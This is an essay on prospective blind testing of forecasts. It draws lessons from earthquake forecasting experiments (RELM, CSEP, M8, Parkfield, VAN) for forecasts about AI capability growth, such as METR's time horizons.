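# Prospective blind testing of forecasts about AI progress and risk, and what earthquake forecasting teaches about it

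## What it means to test a forecast before the outcome is known

In a prospective test, forecasters fix the forecast, its target and the scoring method before the outcome exists. Seismologists have developed this practice further than most scientists. Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM), a Californian working group formed in 2001, invited competing forecasts of the state's earthquakes and compared them with the earthquakes that occurred between 2006 and 2011. Its successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), has testing centres from California to Japan that store or run submitted forecasts and score them by published rules. In *Critical questions about CSEP, in the spirit of Dave, Yan, and Ilya*, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer call CSEP a most remarkable scientific achievement, but concede that it has not come close to achieving everything people first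 hoped it would.

People now make high-stakes forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), such as when a system will do a day's programming unaided or how likely such systems are to cause a catastrophe. Often nobody has agreed beforehand what would count as a correct forecast. The question is which parts of the seismologists' institution carry over to AI and which work only because of features specific to earthquakes.

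### Three kinds of test

A retrospective test compares a method's forecasts with outcomes its builders already knew. In a pseudo-prospective test, the builders calibrate the method on data up to some past date and then forecast a later period that is also past. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019) uses this design. It fits the models to earthquakes up to the end of 1998, forecasts 1999 to 2003, then moves forward a year and repeats, until the last forecast covers 2012 to 2016. In a prospective test, the builders forecast earthquakes that have not happened yet. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, rank prospective tests above the other two because modellers may unknowingly tailor a method to events they remember.

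Suppose a damaging earthquake strikes a region in about half of all years. An analyst has a ten-year record and 1,000 candidate warning signs, such as well levels, radon readings and complaints about barking dogs. None of the signs is related to earthquakes, and each is equally likely to be on or off in any year. A given sign then has an 11 in 1,024 chance of matching at least nine of the ten years, so the analyst should expect about eleven of the 1,000 signs to do so. Any one of the eleven, published alone, would look like a discovery, but it should match only about five of the next ten years.

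Withholding some of the record gives only limited protection against luck. Suppose the analyst keeps back five further years and tests the eleven surviving signs on them. The chance that at least one gets four or more of the five years right by luck alone is about 90%. If the analyst then reports only that sign, the result is pseudo-prospective and worthless. A prospective test over the next five years would be just as likely to produce a lucky success, but all eleven signs would be registered beforehand, so anyone could count the failures.

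Bray and Schoenberg (2013), in *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting*, wrote that prospective experiments effectively eliminate concerns about overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in past data. In a later essay, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer are more cautious, noting that an overfitted or merely lucky model may still do well for several years. Prospective testing keeps this problem as small as possible. They contrast it with twentieth-century seismology, when researchers proposed many models on retrospective evidence and later found that the models did poorly on new earthquakes. They compare that period to medicine before controlled trials, when many published reports favoured an operation called the portacaval shunt, which later experiments showed to be ineffective.

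*Earthquake forecasting* (2013), a mathematical treatment of precursors (signals that come before earthquakes), explains why even a real precursor has a lower measured efficiency on future events than on past ones. The analyst has adjusted the precursor's settings to suit the historical catalogue. With time, the efficiency measured on future events approaches the retrospective value.

A high score also means little unless we know what a simple method would have scored. Seismologists therefore score forecasts against a reference model, a simple forecast that others must beat to show skill. Zhang and colleagues recount the case of a neural network with 13,000 adjustable parameters, which DeVries and colleagues built to predict where aftershocks would occur and described in *Nature*. Mignan and Broccardo then matched its results with a two-parameter model. Of 141 papers on earthquake forecasting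 with AI, only 66.9% compared their method with any baseline, and most of those baselines were weak.

Retrospective tests are still useful. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) treats pseudo-prospective tests as preparation for prospective ones, or as a complement where prospective tests are not yet feasible. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) explains that when CSEP opened its Italian experiment in 2009, the organisers tested eighteen submitted five-year forecasts against past earthquakes, partly to check that each file contained what its author had intended. A model that fails on the past data it was built from is unlikely to be worth a five-year prospective test.

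### What "blind" can mean

*New Frontiers in Earthquake Forecasting* (2024), a workshop page from the Statewide California Earthquake Center (SCEC), describes CSEP as infrastructure for "blind evaluation". "Blind" covers three separate protections, and a test can have one without the others.

The most obvious protection is that the outcome does not exist yet, so forecasters cannot look at it. An expert who publishes a dated forecast on a blog has this protection but perhaps no others. For example, the expert can still reinterpret the forecast after the outcome is known.

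Another protection is to automate the forecasts so that modellers can't adjust them. Between August 2007 and August 2018, CSEP's servers produced 51,625 next-day forecasts for California from 27 models, issuing each at midnight without human intervention. Bayona, Serafini and colleagues evaluated them years later in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (2026). If the modellers had been able to adjust a setting each morning, the experiment would have tested their judgement as well as their models. Once the code is frozen, it hardly matters when it is run. Zhang and colleagues accept "delayed" prospective testing, in which the operators run a model late but keep it isolated from everything that happened after the forecast date.

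The remaining protection requires the scorer to apply rules that all parties agreed on beforehand. In the invented example, suppose that "damaging" means magnitude 6 or more, and that one catalogue lists an earthquake at 5.9 while another lists the same earthquake at 6.0. A scorer who could choose the catalogue afterwards could decide which forecast won. The danger is real, since the Italian retrospective tests had to use two catalogues of the country's past earthquakes. CSEP addresses it with an authoritative data source, a single record that everyone accepts in advance as deciding what happened.

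### Predictions, forecasts and two sorts of accuracy

Seismologists use "prediction" for a deterministic statement and "forecast" for a probabilistic one. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prediction that a magnitude 6.5 earthquake will strike San Francisco at 10:30 in the morning on 15 June 2025. Their example of a forecast is a 30% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in the Los Angeles region within ten years. The prediction is wrong if no such earthquake strikes at that time. Neither outcome would refute the forecast, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often but usually don't. The error in such forecasts can be measured only over a series of them.

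Probability forecasts can have poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so earthquakes should occur on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to days that turn out to have earthquakes than to days that don't. If earthquakes occur on one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and the forecasts don't help anyone plan the week. A forecaster who says 4% before every day with an earthquake and 2% before every other day discriminates perfectly, but the probabilities are far too low overall to take at face value.

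On a map, the same trade-off is between spreading probability widely and concentrating it in a few places. To check this balance, Bayona and colleagues use the forecast to simulate many earthquake patterns for each day with earthquakes, then count the share that fit the forecast worse than the real pattern did. If the forecast is right, these shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many days. Too many high shares mean that the forecast spread probability too widely, as one early model did. Too many low shares mean that it concentrated probability too much, as another model did in three major earthquake sequences.

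Human forecasters can also be judged on calibration and discrimination, and some have a good record on both. A superforecaster is a person selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. As with the eleven lucky signs, a good record can be due to luck, because among a thousand guessers a few will do well by chance. The title indicates skill to the extent that the person's accuracy persists on new questions, which also has to be tested prospectively.

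### The minimum of seismology

Magnitude measures the size of an earthquake on a logarithmic scale, where one unit more means about 32 times as much energy. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and they do so with great regularity. The Gutenberg–Richter law puts the number *N* of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more at

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*,

where *a* reflects how active the region is and *b* is close to 1. Each step up of one unit therefore leaves about a tenth as many earthquakes. California's test region had 597 of magnitude 3.95 or more during the eleven years of next-day forecasts. The law then leads one to expect about 60 above 4.95, six above 5.95 and perhaps one above 6.95. There was one of that size, the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010. So the earthquakes that people most want to know about are the ones that supply a test with almost no outcomes.

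Earthquakes also cluster. A large shock sets off aftershocks, whose rate falls away roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model (ETAS), which Yosihiko Ogata proposed in 1988, drops the distinction between main shocks and aftershocks and lets every earthquake trigger others, which may trigger more in their turn. In its simplest form, without locations, the expected rate at time *t* is

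λ(*t*) = μ + Σ *K* · 10^(α(*mᵢ* − *m₀*)) · (*t* − *tᵢ* + *c*)^(−*p*).

Here μ is a steady background rate, and the sum runs over every earlier earthquake *i*, with magnitude *mᵢ* and time *tᵢ*. The factor with α means that a large earthquake triggers more aftershocks than one of magnitude *m₀*, the smallest counted, and the last factor makes this effect decay over time. The modeller estimates the constants *K*, *c* and *p* from past catalogues.

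ETAS captures why the day after a large shock is more dangerous than usual, but it is much less useful for forecasting the large shock itself. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer point out that most versions draw each magnitude independently of everything that came before, so they don't forecast when or where an earthquake is more likely than usual to grow large. Big earthquakes also don't always follow the average pattern. The magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake of 2014, for example, triggered no aftershock of magnitude 3.95 or more.

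### The minimum of AI measurement

AI researchers have no instrument comparable to a seismometer. They mostly measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark stops being informative once the best systems solve nearly all of it. The research organisation METR built a measure, called the time horizon, that allows comparison over a longer period. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

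METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. It then lets the AI try each task six times and fits a curve to the results. With *t* for the human time, the curve has the form

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β governs how fast success falls off with length. The 80% horizon is the shorter duration at which the same curve passes through 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected from METR's report. They imply a β of about 0.8, and so roughly one chance in four on a task of eight hours.

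A 50% time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so the horizon is not the time an AI can work alone. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on any one task can be very different. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

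Models have since improved so fast that their time horizons have become hard to estimate reliably. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes for 80% success. That is about seven times GPT-5's figure from nine months earlier, though on a somewhat larger set of tasks. Estimates at the 50% level were already very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with the tasks behind these figures. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that those capabilities were getting harder to measure.

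The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A forecast of the doubling time is therefore better suited to testing than a forecast that a model will reach an exact number of hours.

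METR's regular series covers public models, but the leading companies hold stronger ones, a further difficulty that has no counterpart in seismology. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models far more powerful than anything the two companies sell. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap to widen, because releasing a model takes effort that a company could put into building the next one. Outsiders sometimes see internal evidence, as the evaluators did for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what those evaluators had found most informative.

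No forecaster has already seen next year's earthquakes. But a forecast of what the best public AI will do next spring may concern a system that already exists and that hundreds of people have used. Those people partly know the outcome, so a test that includes their forecasts is not fully blind. It is close to retrospective for them, though it is prospective for the other entrants.

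## Earthquake predictions judged one at a time

Before the testing centres existed, seismologists argued over predictions one at a time, mostly after the earthquakes had struck, and each side used its own rules. Some of these predictions were careful and had been published in advance in leading journals, with dates and probabilities. Even these were hard to judge because they did not specify details needed for scoring.

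### Seismic gaps around the Pacific

A seismic gap is a stretch of plate boundary that has gone a long time without a large earthquake. According to the gap hypothesis, such stretches are the most dangerous, because a large earthquake releases the strain on a fault, which should then stay quiet until the plates' movement builds the strain up again. In 1979 McCann and colleagues used this idea to colour a map of 125 zones around the Pacific, with red for the highest earthquake potential, orange for the next highest and green for the lowest.

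Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, compared the map with the more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above in the following ten years. They rejected the hypothesis and found that the danger was greater in places that had been active recently. Nishenko and Sykes, who had helped make the map, objected that the forecast was meant for magnitude 7.5 and above. Rong, Jackson and Kagan (2003), in *Seismic gaps and earthquakes*, answered that the 1979 text clearly set the threshold at 7, and then tested both thresholds on twenty years of data. At magnitude 7, earthquakes had struck four or five of the 17 red zones, depending on the catalogue, but about 48% of the orange and green ones. If each red zone had been one and a half times as likely to be struck as an orange one, the chance of five or fewer red zones being struck would have been three in ten thousand.

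McCann and colleagues ranked the colours without giving probabilities, so the testers chose the factor of one and a half themselves. The counts of zones struck by earthquakes are also compatible with all colours being equally dangerous. Rong and colleagues' stronger finding, that red zones had significantly fewer earthquakes, depends on treating every earthquake as independent, although they themselves stress that large earthquakes cluster. The data do rule out what the map was meant to show, that red zones were much more dangerous than the others.

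Nishenko published a more exact forecast in 1991. For each of about 100 zones, he gave the probability that a "characteristic" earthquake, one that supposedly recurs there at much the same size, would strike within five, ten or twenty years of the start of 1989. His probabilities implied 9.2 such earthquakes in the first five years, but Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, found two. They implied more than 17 in the first ten years, but Rong and colleagues counted five. Rong and colleagues' reference model, which smoothed the map of recent earthquakes and assumed a constant rate in each place, implied 3.3 over the same ten years.

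Nishenko had not said how far an earthquake could fall short of the characteristic magnitude and still count. Lowering the threshold by half a magnitude unit adds seven or eight zones, and the total then agrees with the forecast. But the earthquakes were in the wrong zones, and the forecast still did worse than the reference model. At the lower threshold, though, the reference model failed a test of whether the observed pattern was plausible.

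Kagan and Jackson traced the excess partly to the choice of zones. Nishenko could make forecasts for some zones only because these had produced at least two large earthquakes in earlier centuries. Choosing zones this way favors those that happened to have more earthquakes than their long-term average, so it tends to overestimate the rate. The forecast also ignored the quiet time before the first recorded earthquake and after the last, and assumed that a zone releases all its slip in earthquakes of one size.

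These results changed practice slowly. Rong and colleagues found at least 99 papers since 1995 that mentioned seismic gaps in their keywords or abstracts. Most of these papers accepted the hypothesis without addressing its conflict with the Pacific record. More than twenty years later, Schoenberg and Schorlemmer still used the characteristic earthquake as an example of how long scientists and practitioners take to absorb a negative result.

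### Parkfield

Parkfield is a village on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 21.9 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) predicted the next one.

The 1934 earthquake was awkward for them, because it came a decade early. They proposed that a Parkfield earthquake strikes at the latest when stress on the fault reaches a fixed limit, but that a disturbance can occasionally set one off sooner. On that reasoning they left 1934 out and fitted a straight line to the other five dates:

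*T* = 1836.2 + 21.71 *n*,

where *n* numbers the earthquakes from 1857. The seventh falls in early 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years either side, so they expected it before 1993.

The same calculation with all six dates gives 1983, two years before the paper appeared, with an interval of about 17 years on either side. Most of the precision therefore came from setting one earthquake aside. Bakun and Lindh had a physical argument for doing so, but they made it after seeing the dates. They also acknowledged the small sample. In a note at the end, they called the significance of the interval "extremely limited" and gave a different estimate, a 67% chance of the earthquake by the spring of 1993. If earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate, the chance would have been 31%.

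No such earthquake came. How much that counts against the prediction depends on whether the prediction was the 67% estimate or the 95% interval. If earthquakes were random, there was a 69% chance that none would come in the window. The 67% estimate implied a 33% chance of this, so the failure favours randomness by only about two to one. The 95% interval implied only a 2.5% chance that the earthquake would come after the window, so the failure favours randomness by about 28 to one.

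A magnitude 6 earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the window closed. CISN, the California Integrated Seismic Network, notes that it ruptured from southeast to northwest, the reverse of 1922, 1934 and 1966. It also had no foreshock, whereas a magnitude 5 shock had come 17 minutes before both the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes. Bakun and Lindh had defined characteristic earthquakes as repeats with the same mechanism, size and location and, "in some cases", the same epicentre and direction of rupture. Under that definition, the 2004 earthquake could be counted either as the predicted one arriving late or as a different one.

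Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argued that the earthquake did not fulfil the prediction. They argued that it was late, differed in character from the one predicted, and was to be expected under a simple null hypothesis anyway. They considered the original prediction too vague to meet the accepted definition of a prediction, and thought an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely by chance. They also warned that later versions of the characteristic earthquake model are harder to refute because they let neighbouring fault segments interact and allow for uncertain parameters.

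Parkfield was much more successful as an experiment than as a prediction. Seismologists had surrounded the fault with instruments because they expected an earthquake there. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake and the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (2006) reports that the rupture stayed within the expected stretch of fault. Bakun and colleagues reported in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) that the instruments recorded no obvious precursors. This is far better evidence against easily detected warning signs than any search through old records could provide.

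### M8 and the price of an alarm

One earthquake at one place can't show whether a method works. The M8 algorithm, which Keilis-Borok and Kossobokov developed in Moscow, covers most of the world's great earthquake belts, so it can be tested on more earthquakes. It tracks the number of main shocks inside a large circle, how far that number departs from its trend, how tightly the shocks cluster and how many aftershocks they set off. It uses these measures to declare five-year alarms. For earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above, each circle has a radius of 668 km.

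M8 also had the best-designed test of its time. *A test to evaluate the earthquake prediction algorithm, M8* (Healy, Kossobokov and Dewey, 1992) required a documented algorithm, publicly usable code, settings fixed in advance, a defined data source and at least one null hypothesis stated beforehand.

Large alarms catch some earthquakes by luck. Suppose that alarms cover a share τ of the total, with each place weighted by how often target earthquakes strike there. If earthquakes are independent of the alarms, the chance that at least *k* out of *N* fall inside them is

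Σ C(*N*, *i*) τ^*i* (1 − τ)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *N*.

*Testing an earthquake prediction algorithm* (Kossobokov, Healy and Dewey, 1997) compared M8's performance on past earthquakes with its first four years of real predictions. *Testing earthquake prediction algorithms* (Kossobokov, Romashkova and colleagues, 1999) covered 1992 to 1997, and *Earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) extended the record to 2009. The last two rows of the table show the formula's results for Molchan and Romashkova's data.

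| Period and target | Hits | Chance of doing as well by luck | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 to mid-1991, retrospective | 8 of 10 | 2.9% | Kossobokov, Healy and Dewey |
| Mid-1991 to mid-1995, prospective | 5 of 9 | 53% | Kossobokov, Healy and Dewey |
| 1992–1997, magnitude 8 and above | 5 of 5 | under 1% | Kossobokov, Romashkova and colleagues |
| 1992–1997, magnitude 7.5 and above | 10 of 19 | 19% | Kossobokov, Romashkova and colleagues |
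| 1992–2009, magnitude 8 to below 8.5, alarm share 32.5% | 10 of 18 | 3.7% | Molchan and Romashkova |
| The same, alarm share 38.8% | 10 of 18 | 11% | calculated |
| 1998–2009, same magnitudes, alarm share 32.5% | 6 of 14 | 29% | calculated |

The impressive retrospective score fell to the level of luck on new earthquakes. M8 then became famous for its perfect score on the largest earthquakes, but the significance of that score depended on one of the five, near Iturup in the Kuril Islands. The catalogue listed its magnitude as 8.0 until 1997 and 7.9 afterwards. Without it, M8 has four hits out of four. With alarms covering 36% of the total, luck alone would produce that score 1.7% of the time, so the result no longer reaches the 99% significance that Kossobokov and colleagues reported.

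The definition of a target earthquake was also flexible at the upper end. M8's rules set no maximum magnitude, but Molchan and Romashkova left out the magnitude 9.0 Sumatra earthquake of December 2004, on the grounds that an algorithm tuned to magnitude 8 needs much larger circles for an earthquake that big. The argument is reasonable, but M8's proponents made it after the earthquake.

The longest dispute was over the alarm share. There are too few great earthquakes to measure how often each place has them, so M8's developers estimated those rates from small earthquakes. Marzocchi, Sandri and Boschi (2003), in *On the validation of earthquake-forecasting models*, concluded that M8's forecasting ability was "very likely significantly overestimated". Molchan and Romashkova replied that the alarm share is 36.2% when weighted by small earthquakes and 36.3% when weighted by large ones, the method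 Marzocchi and colleagues preferred.

They were right about that comparison, but another choice matters more. Small earthquakes are unusually common relative to large ones around Tonga and the Mariana Islands, where M8 often had alarms. Correcting for this gives the 32.5% in the table, which would otherwise be 38.8%. Molchan and Romashkova have good reasons for the correction, but they chose it when they already knew the outcomes, and whether M8 beats luck at the customary 5% level depends on that choice. One more earthquake could also have moved their cautious estimate from 6.4% to either 3.8% or 9.4%.

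Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, object to the whole calculation because it holds the alarms fixed while imagining different earthquakes, although different earthquakes would have led to different alarms. To show how this can mislead, they tested a deliberately crude rule that, after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. In the records for 2000 to 2004, the rule correctly predicted 85 earthquakes. When they shuffled the dates 1,000 times, it never predicted more than 48. By the usual standard, the rule has highly significant skill, although it uses only the familiar fact that earthquakes cluster. Luen and Stark would instead keep the real earthquakes and test whether a method predicts them better than such a rule. They did not run that comparison for M8, so their objection weakens the evidence for M8's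 skill without showing that it has none.

### VAN

In 1981, Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomicos began predicting earthquakes in Greece from changes in natural electric currents in the ground. Their method is called VAN, after their initials. Each prediction named a place and a magnitude, and it counted as a success if an earthquake was close enough to it in distance, size and time. The number of successes depends largely on how wide those tolerances are. For example, doubling the permitted distance quadruples the area in which an earthquake counts.

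Critics accused the group of adjusting the tolerances afterwards. Varotsos, Lazaridou and Hadjicontis (1996) replied that they had published the tolerances before the disputed period, 1987 to 1989, for all but three of 29 predictions. Kagan (1996), in *VAN Earthquake Predictions*, scored the predictions by the group's own updated rules and found that they formally succeeded. But a simple rule based on clustering did as well or better, and the success was no longer significant once Kagan removed aftershocks and other dependent earthquakes. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "VAN earthquake predictions"*, objected that the calculation had omitted several successful predictions.

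According to Luen and Stark, the two sides could not agree on how many earthquakes VAN had predicted. Kagan and Jackson (1996), in *Statistical tests of VAN earthquake predictions*, also named what counts as a success as one of the key issues. If Varotsos and colleagues are right about the dates of their rules, they have answered the charge that they changed their rules afterwards, but not the point about clustering. If a method does no better than predicting more earthquakes where some have just occurred, its results don't show that its electrical measurements help.

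Jackson (1996) also raised physical doubts in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, arguing that a method without statistical proof should at least be plausible. For instance, one would expect a signal during the earthquake as well as before it, but VAN had none during it.

### "Earthquakes cannot be predicted"

Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) argued in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* that much of the Earth's crust is close to failure, so any small earthquake may grow into a large one. Whether it grows depends on fine details throughout a large volume of rock, which nobody can measure. They added that people had nearly always identified precursors only after the earthquake. When a group of prediction researchers invited nominations for the best precursors, it received 31, none of which fully met the group's own criteria.

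They also questioned the most famous claimed success, the evacuation before the 1975 Haicheng earthquake in China. Early reports said very few people had died, but an official Chinese publication later listed 1,328 deaths. Many small shocks had shaken the area for over a day beforehand, so some residents may have left without any scientific prediction. The following year, an unpredicted earthquake at Tangshan killed at least 240,000 people.

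The critics published their objections in *Science* under the title *Cannot Earthquakes Be Predicted?* (1997). Max Wyss pointed out that foreshocks precede 10% to 30% of large earthquakes by days to months, which suggests a preparatory process that better measurements might detect. He also noted that some hypotheses, including M8, were clearly formulated and had been tested in real time. Richard Aceves and Stephen Park argued that each trial takes years because researchers have to wait for an earthquake, and admitted that some in their field had been too quick both to promise results and to declare experiments failures.

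Geller and colleagues replied that nobody can tell a foreshock from any other small earthquake until the large one arrives. By "prediction" they meant something reliable and precise enough to justify a response such as an evacuation, and their reply is a strong argument against that. It is a weaker answer to Wyss, because a method could predict large earthquakes better than chance and still be no help in deciding whether to evacuate. Molchan and Romashkova later made this distinction for M8, conceding that hardly anyone could use an alarm 1,300 km across. The failures up to 1997 justified the claim that nobody had demonstrated useful prediction, but the claim that nobody ever could relied on a theory of how earthquakes grow, which those failures did not test.

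The judges were seldom neutral either. M8's developers helped write and score its test. Jackson and Kagan co-wrote the 1997 paper, led the tests of the gap forecasts, wrote the critical assessment of Parkfield and were prominent critics of VAN. Their work was open and mostly persuasive, but a forecaster who failed a test could always say that opponents had chosen the rules. In RELM, by contrast, the competing modellers agreed on the rules before any of the earthquakes happened.

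## How the earthquake testing centres work

RELM's judges were not neutral either. The five researchers who set out its statistical tests in *Earthquake Likelihood Model Testing* (Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues, 2007) had also built forecasts for the project. To guard against bias, the rules left them almost nothing to decide once the test had begun. Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, describe the aim as forecasts with "zero degrees of freedom", scored on data that nobody reinterprets afterwards.

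### A forecast as a table of numbers

A five-year RELM forecast was a table listing the number of earthquakes the modeller expected in each location and magnitude range between 1 January 2006 and 1 January 2011. It covered California and a margin of about one degree around the state, enough to include any earthquake that could shake it. The organisers divided this region into 7,682 cells measuring 0.1 degrees each way, or about 11 km by 9 km. They divided magnitudes into steps of 0.1 from 4.95 to 8.95, with a single bin for everything above that. Each cell therefore had 41 magnitude bins, and the whole table had almost 315,000.

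Most entries are tiny. An entry of 0.0001 means about one chance in 10,000 of an earthquake of that size in that cell. Adding up a forecast's entries gives the total number of earthquakes expected. For the first two and a half years, the forecasts that included aftershocks gave totals between 7 and 36, though some covered only part of the region. *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*, by Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, reports 12 earthquakes in that period.

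The organisers turned the entries into probabilities by assuming a Poisson distribution, which treats earthquakes as independent of one another. They knew this was wrong, because earthquakes cluster, and they found that a distribution with a wider spread fitted counts of Californian earthquakes from 1932 to 2004 much better. But the modellers had already built their forecasts on the Poisson assumption, so the organisers kept it.

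A common format makes forecasts comparable but excludes some kinds. RELM did not accept alarms like those of M8, or forecasts of which faults would rupture, because nobody had specified how to test them. By 2015 CSEP had a prototype for evaluating M8, but it has had less success with faults. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer report that nobody has found a way to match earthquakes to fault segments without case-by-case human decisions. This gap is serious because the fault-based parts of official hazard models account for most of the hazard.

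Modellers could mask cells where their method did not apply, and one forecast covered only 8% of the region. The scoring ignored masked cells, and a comparison of two forecasts used only the cells that both covered. Some modellers forecast only main shocks, so the organisers had to separate these from aftershocks, although no physical measurement can distinguish them. The organisers chose an algorithm and its settings in advance, which prevented an argument about the first earthquake of the test but did not ensure that it was classified correctly. With the standard settings, the algorithm classed this earthquake as a main shock. With settings drawn at random from a plausible range, the algorithm assigned it to a cluster 79% of the time.

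Seventeen forecasts met the deadline of 1 January 2006. Ebel and colleagues then found errors at some locations in their two forecasts, and sent corrected versions on 12 November 2006. The organisers kept the faulty originals in the test. They also started a second comparison that day, with the corrected versions and all the other forecasts, which left out the two target earthquakes that had occurred in the preceding months. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) therefore describes an experiment with 17 forecasts, while the earlier paper counted 19.

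Ebel and colleagues could improve their forecasts after finding mistakes, but they could not erase the old forecasts or claim credit for earthquakes that had already happened.

### From tables to installed code

A five-year table doesn't have to be updated after the deadline, and the organisers could go on testing the unchanged RELM forecasts for years after 2011. But a next-day model has to take account of yesterday's earthquakes, so it must produce a new table every day. Schorlemmer and Gerstenberger (2007), in *RELM Testing Center*, therefore required modellers to hand over the source code for one-day and one-year models. They added that results can be reproduced at any time only if the models are installed at the centre.

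CSEP put this into practice in September 2007, when SCEC opened a testing centre in Los Angeles with a grant from the W. M. Keck Foundation. SCEC's *Release of CSEP Testing Center Software* (2007) lists two initial next-day models, ETAS and STEP, alongside the RELM tables. STEP (Short-Term Earthquake Probability) is an aftershock model that adjusts its settings to each sequence as data come in.

*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how the centre prepared models such as Jiancang Zhuang's version of ETAS, which ran for the whole experiment. Zhuang's method estimated that model's constants from more than 4,700 earthquakes between 1898 and the end of 1984, and the constants then stayed fixed. Staff installed each model on a development machine and checked that it reproduced forecasts generated elsewhere.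 They then tested it on a second machine for weeks or months, using inputs for which the modellers had supplied the correct outputs. After these tests, they moved it to the machine that issued the real forecasts. From that point the centre barred modellers from touching their own models (Graham, Bayona and colleagues, *Advancements in pyCSEP*).

Each day the centre gave every model the same list of past earthquakes from the catalogue of the Advanced National Seismic System (ANSS), a network of American monitoring agencies. Each model then produced a table of forecasts for the 24 hours from midnight, Universal Time. The daily tables started at magnitude 3.95 instead of 4.95, so they had 391,782 bins. When the day was over, the centre's public test code scored the forecasts against the earthquakes recorded in the same catalogue. The centre stored the forecasts, the input data and the system's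 configuration.

Because the forecasts started at midnight each day, the models could not respond to an earthquake until the following midnight. The El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake struck on 4 April 2010, after the models had issued that day's forecasts, and Bayona and colleagues found that all of those forecasts were too low. An agency would want to update its forecast within minutes of such an earthquake. The test measured how well the models worked on a daily schedule, so it may understate their value in an emergency.

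Keeping modellers away from their models also made mistakes harder to fix. An acceptance test compares the installed code's output with the output the modellers expect, so it can miss an error that affects both. Bayona and colleagues found that the forecast files of one model by Kagan and Jackson implied more than 4,000 times its published earthquake rate, and called for a review of the code eight years after the experiment had ended.

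The centre controlled only one kind of input. Some CSEP models also use measurements of how the Earth's crust deforms. Schoenberg and Schorlemmer point out that CSEP never adopted an authoritative source for these data, so two models could differ because of their data rather than their ideas.

### When the catalogue changes

Under RELM's rules, each earthquake's magnitude was the one reported in the ANSS catalogue, on whatever scale the catalogue used. This settles which record counts but does not remove measurement error, and seismologists often revise an earthquake's magnitude or location as they analyse more recordings.

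Small revisions to magnitudes near the threshold can change which earthquakes count in a test. Of the 12 earthquakes in the first half of the RELM test, five had magnitudes of 5.01 or less. Lowering any of these by 0.07 would have removed it from the test, and raising the magnitudes of slightly smaller earthquakes could have added others. To account for this, the organisers made 1,000 copies of the catalogue. In each copy, they shifted the magnitudes and locations at random, within the errors that the catalogue's compilers considered likely, and then repeated the tests. If a model passes with some copies and fails with others, its result depends on measurement error.

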